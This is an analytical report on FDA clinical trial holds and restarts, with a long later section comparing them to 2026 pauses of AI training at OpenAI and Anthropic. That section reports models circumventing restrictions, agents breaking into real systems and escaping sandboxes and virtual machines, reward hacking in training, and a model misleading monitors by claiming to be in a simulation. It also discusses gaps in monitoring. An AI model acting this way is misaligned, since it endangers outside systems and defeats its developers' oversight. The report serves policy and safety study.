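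MAGNITUDE's participants tended to be older than MAGNITUDE-2's, and the trial was much larger, with more than 650 of an expected 1,200 patients already recruited. William Blair's analysts thought both differences had probably led FDA to examine it more closely. Releasing MAGNITUDE-2, the lower-risk trial, first was sensible, but it gave FDA almost no information about MAGNITUDE's safety. Only about five weeks separated the two decisions. Even if all 60 MAGNITUDE-2 patients received nex-z, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them experienced a harm that affects 1 patient in 300.

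MAGNITUDE itself will be a better check. If all of the roughly 550 remaining patients received nex-z, there would be about an 84% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-300 harm, though any patients on placebo would lower that chance. But FDA and Intellia would learn of the remaining danger from an injury to another patient. Evercore ISI, another investment bank, called the safety changes "modest" and noted that the cause of the liver toxicity was still unknown. Its analysts expected some doctors and patients to wait for more information even if the trials succeeded.

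### Lorigerlimab: four severe events and a revised protocol

Lorigerlimab is a cancer antibody from the US company MacroGenics. It blocks two proteins, PD-1 and CTLA-4, that restrain the immune system, so it can also lead immune cells to attack healthy organs. In 2026, MacroGenics resumed enrollment under a revised protocol after severe events in four patients.

With four cases, rather than the single patient in MAGNITUDE, investigators can check whether the patients had the same illness, took the same medicine or fell ill at the same point in treatment. But they can easily find a shared trait that is only a coincidence. If they examine 20 unrelated traits, each present in half of all patients, about one should appear in all four patients by chance. An exclusion based on that trait would keep people out of the trial without making it safer. Before excluding patients for a shared trait, the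 sponsor should check how common it is among patients who took the drug without harm, and look for a biological reason why it would matter.

The number of patients treated also matters. Four severe events among 40 patients would suggest a risk of 10%, and a restart with 20 patients would probably produce another if the risk had not changed. Four among 400 would suggest a risk of 1%, and a restart with 20 patients would produce no severe events about 82% of the time, even if the revised protocol had changed nothing.

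### Restarting without a known cause

Under FDA's rules, a sponsor can restart a trial without explaining what caused an injury, as long as it satisfies the agency that the trial can proceed. A risk can be acceptable even if nobody understands its cause, provided it is small enough compared with the benefit.

The case for restarting depends mainly on what patients lose by waiting. Suppose a drug kills 1 patient in 300 through an unexplained liver injury but prevents 1 death in 50 from the disease. For every 300 patients who would have been treated, keeping the trial closed until researchers understood the injury would prevent one death but allow six others. Researchers might also never find the cause without treating more patients, since they can learn only so much from one or two cases. With closer monitoring, they could collect blood samples before and during the next injury and have a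 better chance of explaining it.

Sponsors rarely know these numbers at the time of a restart. The trial is meant to find out how well the drug works, so the sponsor may be weighing an actual injury against a benefit it only hopes for. It may not know the risk well either, particularly if the first injury came early in the trial. If it doesn't know what caused the injury, it also can't be sure that its eligibility rules exclude the people most at risk or that its tests will give enough warning. Participants can still consent to an unexplained risk, but the sponsor can't tell them whether they are especially vulnerable.

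The balance also depends on what other treatments patients have. Ebola patients in 2014 had no proven drug, which made an unexplained immune reaction easier to accept. Patients with transthyretin heart disease already have approved treatments, such as tafamidis, so they lose less by waiting for a new one. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit to offset the risk, so FDA was right to set a stricter limit on TKM-Ebola for them.

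When the cause of the harm is unknown, a restart is easiest to defend if at least one of its conditions would limit the harm whatever the cause. Stopping a daily drug at the first abnormal test can do this if the damage is reversible and develops slowly enough to catch. Staggered dosing can do it if the harm appears quickly. Excluding some patients depends much more on being right about who is vulnerable.

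By this standard, nex-z is a difficult case. Frequent enzyme tests should detect an injury whatever its cause, but the treatment can't be withdrawn, and steroids might not work. However, hundreds of patients had enrolled and severe liver injuries appeared to be uncommon, so FDA could estimate the risk better than it could have in an early trial. Restarting was therefore defensible, provided the consent form disclosed to new participants that the cause was unknown and the protocol specified what would happen after another severe injury. Restarting would have been much harder to justify if the same injury had occurred among the first 20 patients.

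## What the record shows about holds and restarts

The public knows about the holds on nex-z and TKM-Ebola because the drugs' makers announced them. Such cases can't show how often FDA stops trials or how many of those trials resume. FDA's own records could, but the agency has released only parts of them, and the most detailed figures are more than ten years old.

### How often FDA imposes holds, and why

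Those figures cover every first IND that CDER received in fiscal year 2013. Researchers with access to the center's internal database read the hold letters and followed each held IND for a year. CDER put 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. The rate was 11.8% for rare diseases and 8.3% for other conditions. Commercial sponsors filed 60 of the held INDs, and research sponsors, such as university doctors, filed 65. Each group submitted about half of all the applications, so their hold rates were similar.

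Problems with the clinical plan contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, manufacturing problems to 60 and animal toxicology to 39. Some holds had more than one cause. Few of the clinical problems involved known harm to people. In 62 of the 67 cases, the plan or its documents had a weakness, such as no rule for stopping treatment. The most common manufacturing fault was a missing certificate of analysis, which records a batch's test results. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section.

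A sponsor can often fix such faults by supplying a document or rewriting the protocol. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what happens after a drug injures someone in a running trial. They also leave out CBER's holds.

Some kinds of product are put on hold or withdrawn more often than others. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 INDs for plant-based drugs that FDA received through 2020. About a quarter were initially put on hold or withdrawn. Because that figure includes withdrawals, it isn't directly comparable with CDER's 8.9%.

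Newer counts include holds on running trials but don't list the reasons for them. According to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), CDER imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years and nearly double the 198 it imposed in 2012. Of the 380, 259 were full and 121, about a third, were partial. Bioprocess Online (2023) reported that full holds are more likely for new INDs and partial holds for active ones, which makes sense because a new IND often covers only one trial.

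Part of the increase probably reflects the growing number of drugs in testing. CDER had 10,223 INDs with activity in fiscal year 2013. For 2025, FDA's *CDER DRUG AND NON-BIOSIMILAR BIOLOGIC INDs WITH ACTIVITY* lists 15,124, about 48% more, even though it leaves out some types of IND. If the 2022 number was similar to the 2025 one, CDER's 380 holds amounted to about 2.5 per 100 active INDs. That is much lower than 8.9% because most active INDs have already passed their first review.

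At CBER, by contrast, holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. The center imposed 115 holds of all kinds in 2022.

A third count is too high to fit with these. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) summarized a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found an average of 664 holds a year across FDA from 2017 to 2021. In Pink Sheet's data, the highest annual totals were 380 for CDER, 147 for CBER's cell and gene therapies, and 95 for CBER's other products. Even if all three peaks had come in the same year, they would total only 622. The two counts must use different definitions of a hold, perhaps because one counts a hold again each time FDA continues it. Their figures therefore can't be combined to show a trend.

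### How long holds last and what follows them

Of the 125 INDs that CDER held in fiscal year 2013, 64 came off hold within a year, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). Sponsors should not plan on 111 days, because the median leaves out the 61 INDs that were still on hold after a year or that sponsors had withdrawn. If all 125 were ranked by how soon they were released, the middle one would be the 63rd, which was the second slowest of the 64. The typical wait may therefore have been close to 11 months.

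FDA released 19 of 25 INDs for rare diseases from hold within a year, compared with 45 of 100 for other conditions. Sponsors of rare-disease drugs may try harder to keep a program going, or reviewers may help them more, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody has published a count that follows held drugs through to approval or failure. Pink Sheet listed six companies' holds, five of which FDA had lifted at least in part after two to twelve months. That is a much higher rate than CDER's 51%, but the list includes only holds that companies chose to announce and a journalist selected. Several also involved trials already under way, where the sponsor had invested more and had patients waiting. One of the drugs, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, won accelerated approval in 2023, five years after its two-month hold.

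### Why China's suspended trials are not a guide to FDA holds

China's public registry of drug trials offers a fuller record of stopped trials. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2021) found 298 trials suspended between January 2013 and December 2019, among 9,542 registered. All 298 were voluntary pauses by sponsors rather than regulatory holds, and only five were partial.

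| | First INDs held by CDER, fiscal year 2013 | Trials suspended in China, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the work | FDA | Sponsors |
| Share stopped | 125 of 1,410 INDs (8.9%) | 298 of 9,542 trials (3.1%) |
| Restarted | 64 of 125 (51%) | 26 of 294 (9%) |
| Follow-up | One year for each IND | Until the end of the study, whenever the suspension began |

The 3.1% measures how often sponsors changed their plans, so it can't be read as a rate for FDA. Among the 282 suspensions with a recorded reason, 47 involved business strategy, 40 the protocol, and only 21 safety. Nearly a third of the suspended trials were bioequivalence studies, which check whether a copy of a drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. Su and colleagues also used "partial" differently from FDA, to mean a suspension that affected only some countries or research centers. A sponsor that stopped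 only its highest dose would not have met that definition. Four of the five partial suspensions happened because a multinational trial reached full enrollment before its Chinese sites had enrolled anyone.

The low restart rate doesn't show that FDA's procedure works better either, because some sponsors had stopped for commercial reasons and did not want to resume, and some trials had been suspended only briefly when the study ended. Even so, the outcomes of the 21 trials suspended for safety are worrying: one had restarted, four had ended and 16 were still suspended. According to Su and colleagues, China had no rules for lifting a suspension, so a sponsor could leave a trial suspended without deciding its future. They recommended a time limit modeled on FDA's inactive status.

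The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is also a poor place to look for FDA holds, because most of its stopped trials ended for other reasons. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to classify the reasons given for 28,561 stopped trials in the registry. About 37% had enrolled too few people, and only 3.4% had stopped over safety or side effects.

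### What the public doesn't see

FDA treats INDs as confidential. In *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, a report from a consumer advocacy group, Ulrich and Lurie (2025) noted that the agency does not release the safety or efficacy information behind its holds. Journalists have used freedom-of-information requests to get the total number of holds, but the reasons for most individual holds remain private unless the sponsor announces them.

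Listed companies must tell investors about events that could significantly affect the company's value, but universities have no shareholders and private companies can often stay silent. Since research sponsors had filed more than half of the INDs that CDER placed on hold in fiscal year 2013, announcements probably miss a large share of holds. Announcements also overrepresent lifted holds, because companies have good reason to publicize them and little reason to mention programs they have dropped.

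The announcements can be incomplete as well. No public study compares hold letters with what companies said about them, but two FDA analyses of marketing applications suggest how much might be missing. One, cited by Ulrich and Lurie, covered 103 refuse-to-file letters, in which FDA declines to review an inadequate application. Companies disclosed 15.5% of the letters, and those disclosures covered 5.4% of the problems FDA had identified. The other analysis, from 2015, appears in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). It found that companies announcing a rejection left out 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns.

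A company announcing a hold has similar reasons to be selective. Its statement is good evidence that a hold exists, but weaker evidence about what FDA objected to or why it later agreed to a restart.

### The dispute over publishing rejection letters

The FDA's rejection letters to companies seeking drug approval used to be nearly as hard to obtain. In July 2025, the agency posted more than 200 of them, though most were already available in the files of drugs it had later approved. In September, it released 89 more for unapproved drugs and promised to publish new letters as it issued them.

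The policy soon met legal objections. FDA's regulations generally forbid the agency to reveal that an unapproved application exists, unless the application is already public. BioSpace (2026) quoted Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, who said that publishing certain letters is "just not legal." An unnamed drug company also petitioned FDA through the law firm Covington & Burling, arguing that some letters contained confidential details that could help competitors. Fierce Biotech reported that the company also asked FDA to give companies a larger role in the disclosure process.

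FDA suspended publication of complete response letters in April 2026, then posted 14 new ones on July 10, according to Fierce Biotech (2026). It has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them, and RAPS reported that it planned to propose a supporting rule in October. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) gave October 17 as FDA's deadline for answering the petition. On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause in publication.

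In between, on October 2, FDA published a transparency roadmap, which does not appear to cover hold letters. The plans that Studna (2026) lists in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities* concern rejection letters, applications, new testing methods, labels and inspection records. The closest plan is to ask sponsors to announce an IND when they file it. This would be voluntary, and knowing that an IND exists doesn't reveal whether it is on hold. But such announcements could weaken FDA's main legal reason for secrecy, and Ulrich and Lurie argue that disclosing investigational products would open the way to releasing hold letters.

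Studna also described an agreement that FDA signed in August 2026 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. FDA can now share nonpublic information that the SEC may use to check company filings. A company that misdescribed a hold would be more likely to get caught, although the public still wouldn't see the letter.

The safety case for publication is stronger for hold letters than for rejection letters. A rejected drug is not on the market for that use, whereas a hold may reveal a danger to people taking a similar drug in another company's trial. The commercial objection is also stronger, because a drug in early testing may be years from sale, which gives competitors more time to use what they learn. Redaction also takes staff time. FDA abandoned an earlier plan to publish rejection letters after concluding that the health benefit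 didn't justify the effort. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* quoted a critic who thought investment analysts were the main users of published rejection letters.

A short public record of each hold would avoid much of this problem. It could give the legal ground, scope, dates and conditions for restart, and leave out trial results and details of how the drug is made. Researchers could then calculate most of the rates missing from this section, and reviewers would have little to redact.

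### Do holds cost too much?

Even a partial hold can wipe out much of a small company's market value. Bright Minds Biosciences lost 52% of its value on November 2, 2026, after FDA put a partial hold on a planned Phase 2 trial of its lead drug, BMB-101 (BioWorld, 2026). Biohaven fell much less after the opakalim hold. A company whose shares have collapsed may struggle to pay for the studies FDA wants.

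But a fall in share price reflects both the cost of the hold and the news that the drug may be dangerous, which would lower the drug's value even if FDA let the trial continue. To separate the two effects, researchers could look at cases in which the company disclosed the safety problem some time before FDA acted. Any further fall when FDA imposed the hold would be a better estimate of the hold's cost.

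Critics also argue that FDA imposes holds it could avoid. In March 2023, two members of Congress wrote to CBER's director, Peter Marks, about a reported increase in holds on cell and gene therapies. They thought discussion could have resolved some of them. Pink Sheet's data show that these holds had fallen by half since 2018, which contradicts the reported increase but doesn't settle whether some holds were unnecessary. Marks blamed the holds on inexperienced sponsors, incomplete applications, a rise in the number of trials and his center's workload.

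Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers may begin rounds of questions on day 29 of the first 30-day review, and that some trials never come off hold. He noted suspicions that FDA asks these late questions to buy time. This could be checked against FDA's records, which should show when reviewers first raised each question and whether the answer changed their decision. The practice would be easier to defend if most late questions exposed real hazards, while the suspicions would be more credible if sponsors usually answered with information already in the file.

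Others say the rules drive early trials abroad. A meeting brief from DCRI (2026), Duke University's clinical research institute, argued that heavy manufacturing requirements and FDA feedback on matters beyond safety can delay the start of US trials by years compared with other countries. A roundtable report by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports FDA's work, recommended clearer communication about holds. The foundation disclosed that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, paid for the roundtable.

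Holds alone are unlikely to explain years-long delays for most sponsors. In fiscal year 2013, about 96% of first INDs could proceed within a year of filing or of the hold. But sponsors may spend months on extra studies before filing to avoid a hold, and counts of holds don't include that time. Besides its pilot program for first-in-human trials, FDA has opened a contact center for Phase 1 questions and clarified which manufacturing data it needs, which it says can save companies 6 to 12 months. A fair test of these changes would compare the time from choosing a drug to treating the first patient before and after they were made.

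Conditions may also have worsened since the last published counts. Charlie Paterson, a consultant interviewed by Studna's publication, said reduced capacity at the FDA had led to "more conservative holds before studies even begin." Pink Sheet's figures end in mid-2023, which is too early to test his claim.

The effect on patients is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the drug works. Patients who wait for an effective drug may lose months of treatment or die, while those who wait for an ineffective one lose little and may avoid harm. To weigh these outcomes, researchers would need to link the length of each hold to the drug's eventual results, including for drugs that sponsors abandoned.

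### Private negotiations and untested conditions

FDA and the sponsor settle the terms of a restart in private. This lets them discuss trade secrets and unfinished results, but outsiders can't tell whether FDA relaxed a demand because of new evidence or because the sponsor was persistent. MAPS's published correspondence on its cannabis trial is a rare exception. Even sponsors sometimes complain that FDA hasn't explained its decisions. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued FDA in November 2019, claiming that the agency had imposed holds without warning or a reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020, during the lawsuit, but the timing doesn't show whether the lawsuit was the cause. An independent panel could examine a random sample of hold letters and responses in confidence and report how often FDA dropped a condition without new evidence.

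No published study has systematically measured whether restart conditions prevent harm. FDA's performance reports cover how quickly it responds to sponsors, and individual trials are usually too small to show whether excluding more patients or adding a test made a difference.

Comparing injuries before and after restarts would be misleading. Suppose 100 trials each give 100 patients a drug that has a 1% chance of injuring each patient, and FDA stops every trial with at least three injuries. About eight trials would reach that number by chance, with an average of 3.3 injuries each. If all eight restarted unchanged, the next 100 patients in each would have one injury on average, about 70% fewer than before.

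A better test would compare similar patients treated with and without a restart condition. If doctors were unsure whether preventive steroids helped, for instance, they could randomly assign patients to receive them or not. Researchers would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in injuries from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 14,000 in each group to detect a fall from 1 in 300 to 1 in 600.

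No ordinary trial is that large, so evidence about rare harms would have to come from combining many restarts. FDA is well placed to collect it because it already receives the protocols and the reports of serious reactions. For each restart, it could record the conditions, how many people received the drug afterwards, how long investigators followed them, and whether the original harm returned. These records couldn't prove that a condition worked. But if the harm kept returning in trials that relied on the same kind of condition, FDA would have good reason to stop accepting that condition as sufficient by itself.

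## How AI developers paused and restarted training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two US developers of AI models, stopped some of their training and testing after models took unauthorized actions. They later restarted most of it under new restrictions. Every stop was voluntary. No regulator sent either company a hold letter, and no outside authority could refuse a restart.

Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its score. The tasks, with their software and scoring rules, make up an RL environment. Many tasks require the model to write and run code, so developers have it work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The companies also stopped some evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and some inference (running a model to produce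 output).

### OpenAI's long-running model

The first of these pauses affected access to a model, not its training. OpenAI had let some employees use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) reported that this model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused internal use of the model.

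Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to a breach. The monitor can pause a session, but the employee using the model can resume it if they decide the warning was false.

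OpenAI checked the safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of these was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it could run. That rating makes sense if severity means the damage done, but the monitor still missed a command that could have done more harm if it had run.

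The rerun was also a limited test because the model may not have attempted the same actions again. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It did not give the number of tasks or sessions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the remaining risk the way they could for a restarted drug trial with 20 patients.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

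In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that it had resumed such evaluations early that month after fixing some security weaknesses, before it understood the wider implications of what its agents had been doing.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped inference with its most advanced models in its research clusters for work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused RL training of its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks.

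OpenAI's second reason to slow down was the hacking ability of Astra, a model in development. On August 7, the company said Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. That would meet the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

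OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer than the two-week pause. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used the smaller runs to prepare for the large one by studying the models' behavior and testing its safeguards.

OpenAI set two main conditions for resuming work. The first was stronger isolation for code written by models, with network controls designed so that one compromised workload could not by itself open a path to the internet. The second was monitoring of all RL training and tool-using evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems for investigation. OpenAI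 estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed for the inference it covered.

Monitoring protects outside systems only if someone can stop the model in time. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detected a concern. A pause at that point may interrupt an attack that takes days, but it would come too late to prevent a single harmful command.

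OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, said that new safety and security requirements were in place but did not state what results a run needed before it could resume. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so size alone did not determine which runs restarted first.

The same announcement included some encouraging evidence about Astra. In a simulation of the test that had led to the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and further training could change how they behaved.

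### The September pause at OpenAI

About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The controls OpenAI had added over the summer had not kept every model offline. The company said it had contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* helps explain why the earlier restrictions were too weak. After the July breach, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. When OpenAI directed AI agents to attack its defenses, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

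OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

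The main condition for restarting was that frontier models would train without access to the live internet. OpenAI gave them an "offline world" of stored web pages so that they could still practice browsing. This is stronger than closing the particular route a model has used, because it should protect outside systems whatever the model tries. The protection still depends on the isolation holding, and OpenAI's test agents had escaped from the virtual machines that separated them from the underlying computers. The company said it had also fixed the flaws that allowed those escapes.

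OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this wording does not rule out a more difficult route.

OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that OpenAI had not described those improvements. The condition therefore has no measurable end point, unlike a drug protocol that states in advance when the dose can rise. The restriction was still in place on November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

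### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure of its July breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left internet access open.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on August 31 that both had resumed. For internal tests, the company had added an automated classifier that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved its high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments.

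Outside testers had to adopt a set of practices before their work could resume. By default, they were to run cybersecurity tests without internet access and check the isolation before each evaluation. They were also to tell the model which systems were off limits, monitor it continuously and end any run that went beyond the permitted scope.

Anthropic separately paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It built a similar classifier for them, modified so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still paused, some pending manual review and others pending an updated classifier. It is unclear whether these have restarted.

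Anthropic finished new models despite the pause. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October.

Stopping training on particular environments resembles an FDA hold on one trial site, and makes sense if the problem comes from those environments. Anthropic had some evidence that problems can arise this way. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models could earn high scores by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model had misbehaved less before that training. Anthropic cautioned that cheating in training was not the only cause of such behavior.

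Closing an environment also doesn't remove what a model has already learned there. Anthropic had faced this problem in February, when a model called Mythos Preview began earning rewards without doing the assigned work. The company discarded three days of RL training, returned to an earlier saved version and changed the environments before continuing. Drug trials have no equivalent, since doctors can't return a patient to their condition before a dose.

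In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. The company later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic said it was tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

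Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught them. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation misled them. These results support Anthropic's decision to make live blocking a condition of restart.

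### The stops compared

AI developers have no equivalent of an IND to define the scope of a full hold, so a stop counts as full in the table if it covered all training or all internal use of a particular model or group of models. Each of these stops was partial relative to everything the company was doing.

| Work stopped | Extent of the stop | What continued | Conditional restart |
|---|---|---|---|
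| OpenAI: internal use of its long-running model | Full stop for employee access | Training to correct the model's behavior | Limited access, with monitoring of whole sessions |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Partial stop, for two weeks | Other research and customer products | Smaller-scale work, with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Partial stop, until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Run restarted under new safety and security requirements |
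| OpenAI: training and internal inference of its most capable models | Close to a full stop, for 11 days until October 1 | Security tests by AI agents | Training without live internet access |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Partial stop; internal tests paused only briefly | Other evaluations | Stronger isolation and live monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Partial stop, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | Most RL resumed, with a new classifier; some environments still stopped on August 31 |

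### Who judged the restarts

In each case, the company that stopped the work also decided when it was safe to resume. FDA's division directors likewise review their own holds, but they don't lose money while a trial waits. OpenAI said its new security standards had been costly and had delayed its research. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). They had good reason to avoid another breach, but also to keep any pause short.

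By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. These bodies might challenge staff who want to proceed, but they are part of the organization.

Outside researchers examined parts of both companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the two groups found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They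 had not verified the patches when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. But the agreement covers the incidents and does not give METR a vote on whether training can continue.

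Two other METR reviews show how much an outsider's access can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

Researchers had much wider access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. FDA reviewers face less of this conflict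 because they can examine a sponsor's trade secrets without publishing them.

The public often learned of a pause only after work had resumed. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on August 18, after it had ended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's pauses after most of the affected work had restarted. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not explain the new conditions until October 23, so outside experts could not assess them beforehand.

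## Whether halted AI training could be restarted in stages

An AI developer could restart a halted training run in stages, much as a drug company restarts a trial at a lower dose. This would help only if the developer could learn something about the large stages from the small ones, and if the model could do little damage in the meantime. Later patients in a drug trial take the same drug as earlier ones, but a model changes as it trains, so a test result from one stage may no longer hold at the next.

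### Four ways to lower the scale

"Lower scale" could mean four restrictions. The first is to train a smaller model, with fewer adjustable values, on the same tasks. This resembles an animal study more than a low-dose human trial, because the developer is testing a different subject. If the small model never breaks out of its sandbox, that may be because it lacks the skill.

The second is to train the same model with less computation. This is the closest match to a lower dose, because the developer can raise the amount in steps and test the model at each one. However, the effects of training accumulate and remain unless the developer returns to an earlier saved version, whereas most patients clear a drug from their bodies after the last dose.

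The developer could also use fewer or safer RL environments. Removing a flawed environment is like discarding a contaminated batch of a drug, and it works only if the developer can tell which environments are flawed. Removing environments at random could leave the worst one in use.

Finally, the developer could run fewer agents at once or take away some of their tools, such as internet access. Running fewer agents is like an enrollment limit, because it reduces the opportunities for harm without making each agent safer. Taking away a tool limits what each agent can do to people outside the company.

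| Restriction | Closest match in a drug trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Animal study | A larger model may have abilities the small one lacks |
| Less training computation | Lower dose | The model keeps what it has already learned |
| Fewer or safer RL environments | Removing a contaminated batch | The developer may not know which environments are flawed |
| Fewer agents or tools | Enrollment limit, or treatment only in a hospital | The model may behave differently when it gets the tools back |

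A restart order should state which restriction applies, or the developer could choose the cheapest. The best combination is usually a limit on computation, which slows the growth of the model's abilities, and a limit on tools, which protects outsiders if the computation limit is too high.

### What a tenfold cut in computation does

Cutting computation by 90% does not make a model 90% less capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year.

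They separated the effect of computation from that of better methods using the equation *C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *C* is the model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it, and *b* represents the quality of the training method. *k* determines how much capability the developer gains from more computation. Their average estimate of *k* was 0.168.

Under this equation, a tenfold cut in computation lowers capability by *k* × ln(10), or about 0.39 points, which the best models gain in roughly eight months. A hundredfold cut lowers it by 0.77 points, or about 17 months of progress. A run at 10% of the planned computation could therefore produce a model about as capable as the best models from eight months earlier. Such a model might already be able to do serious harm.

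The estimate of *k* is rough. It comes from three families of four Llama models each and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20. At those values, a tenfold cut would set a developer back by six to ten months. The calculation assumes that the developer cuts all of training. If a developer cuts only the RL stage, the model still has everything it learned beforehand, so a stage at "1% of planned RL" may be much less safe than it sounds.

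### Why stages could still be useful

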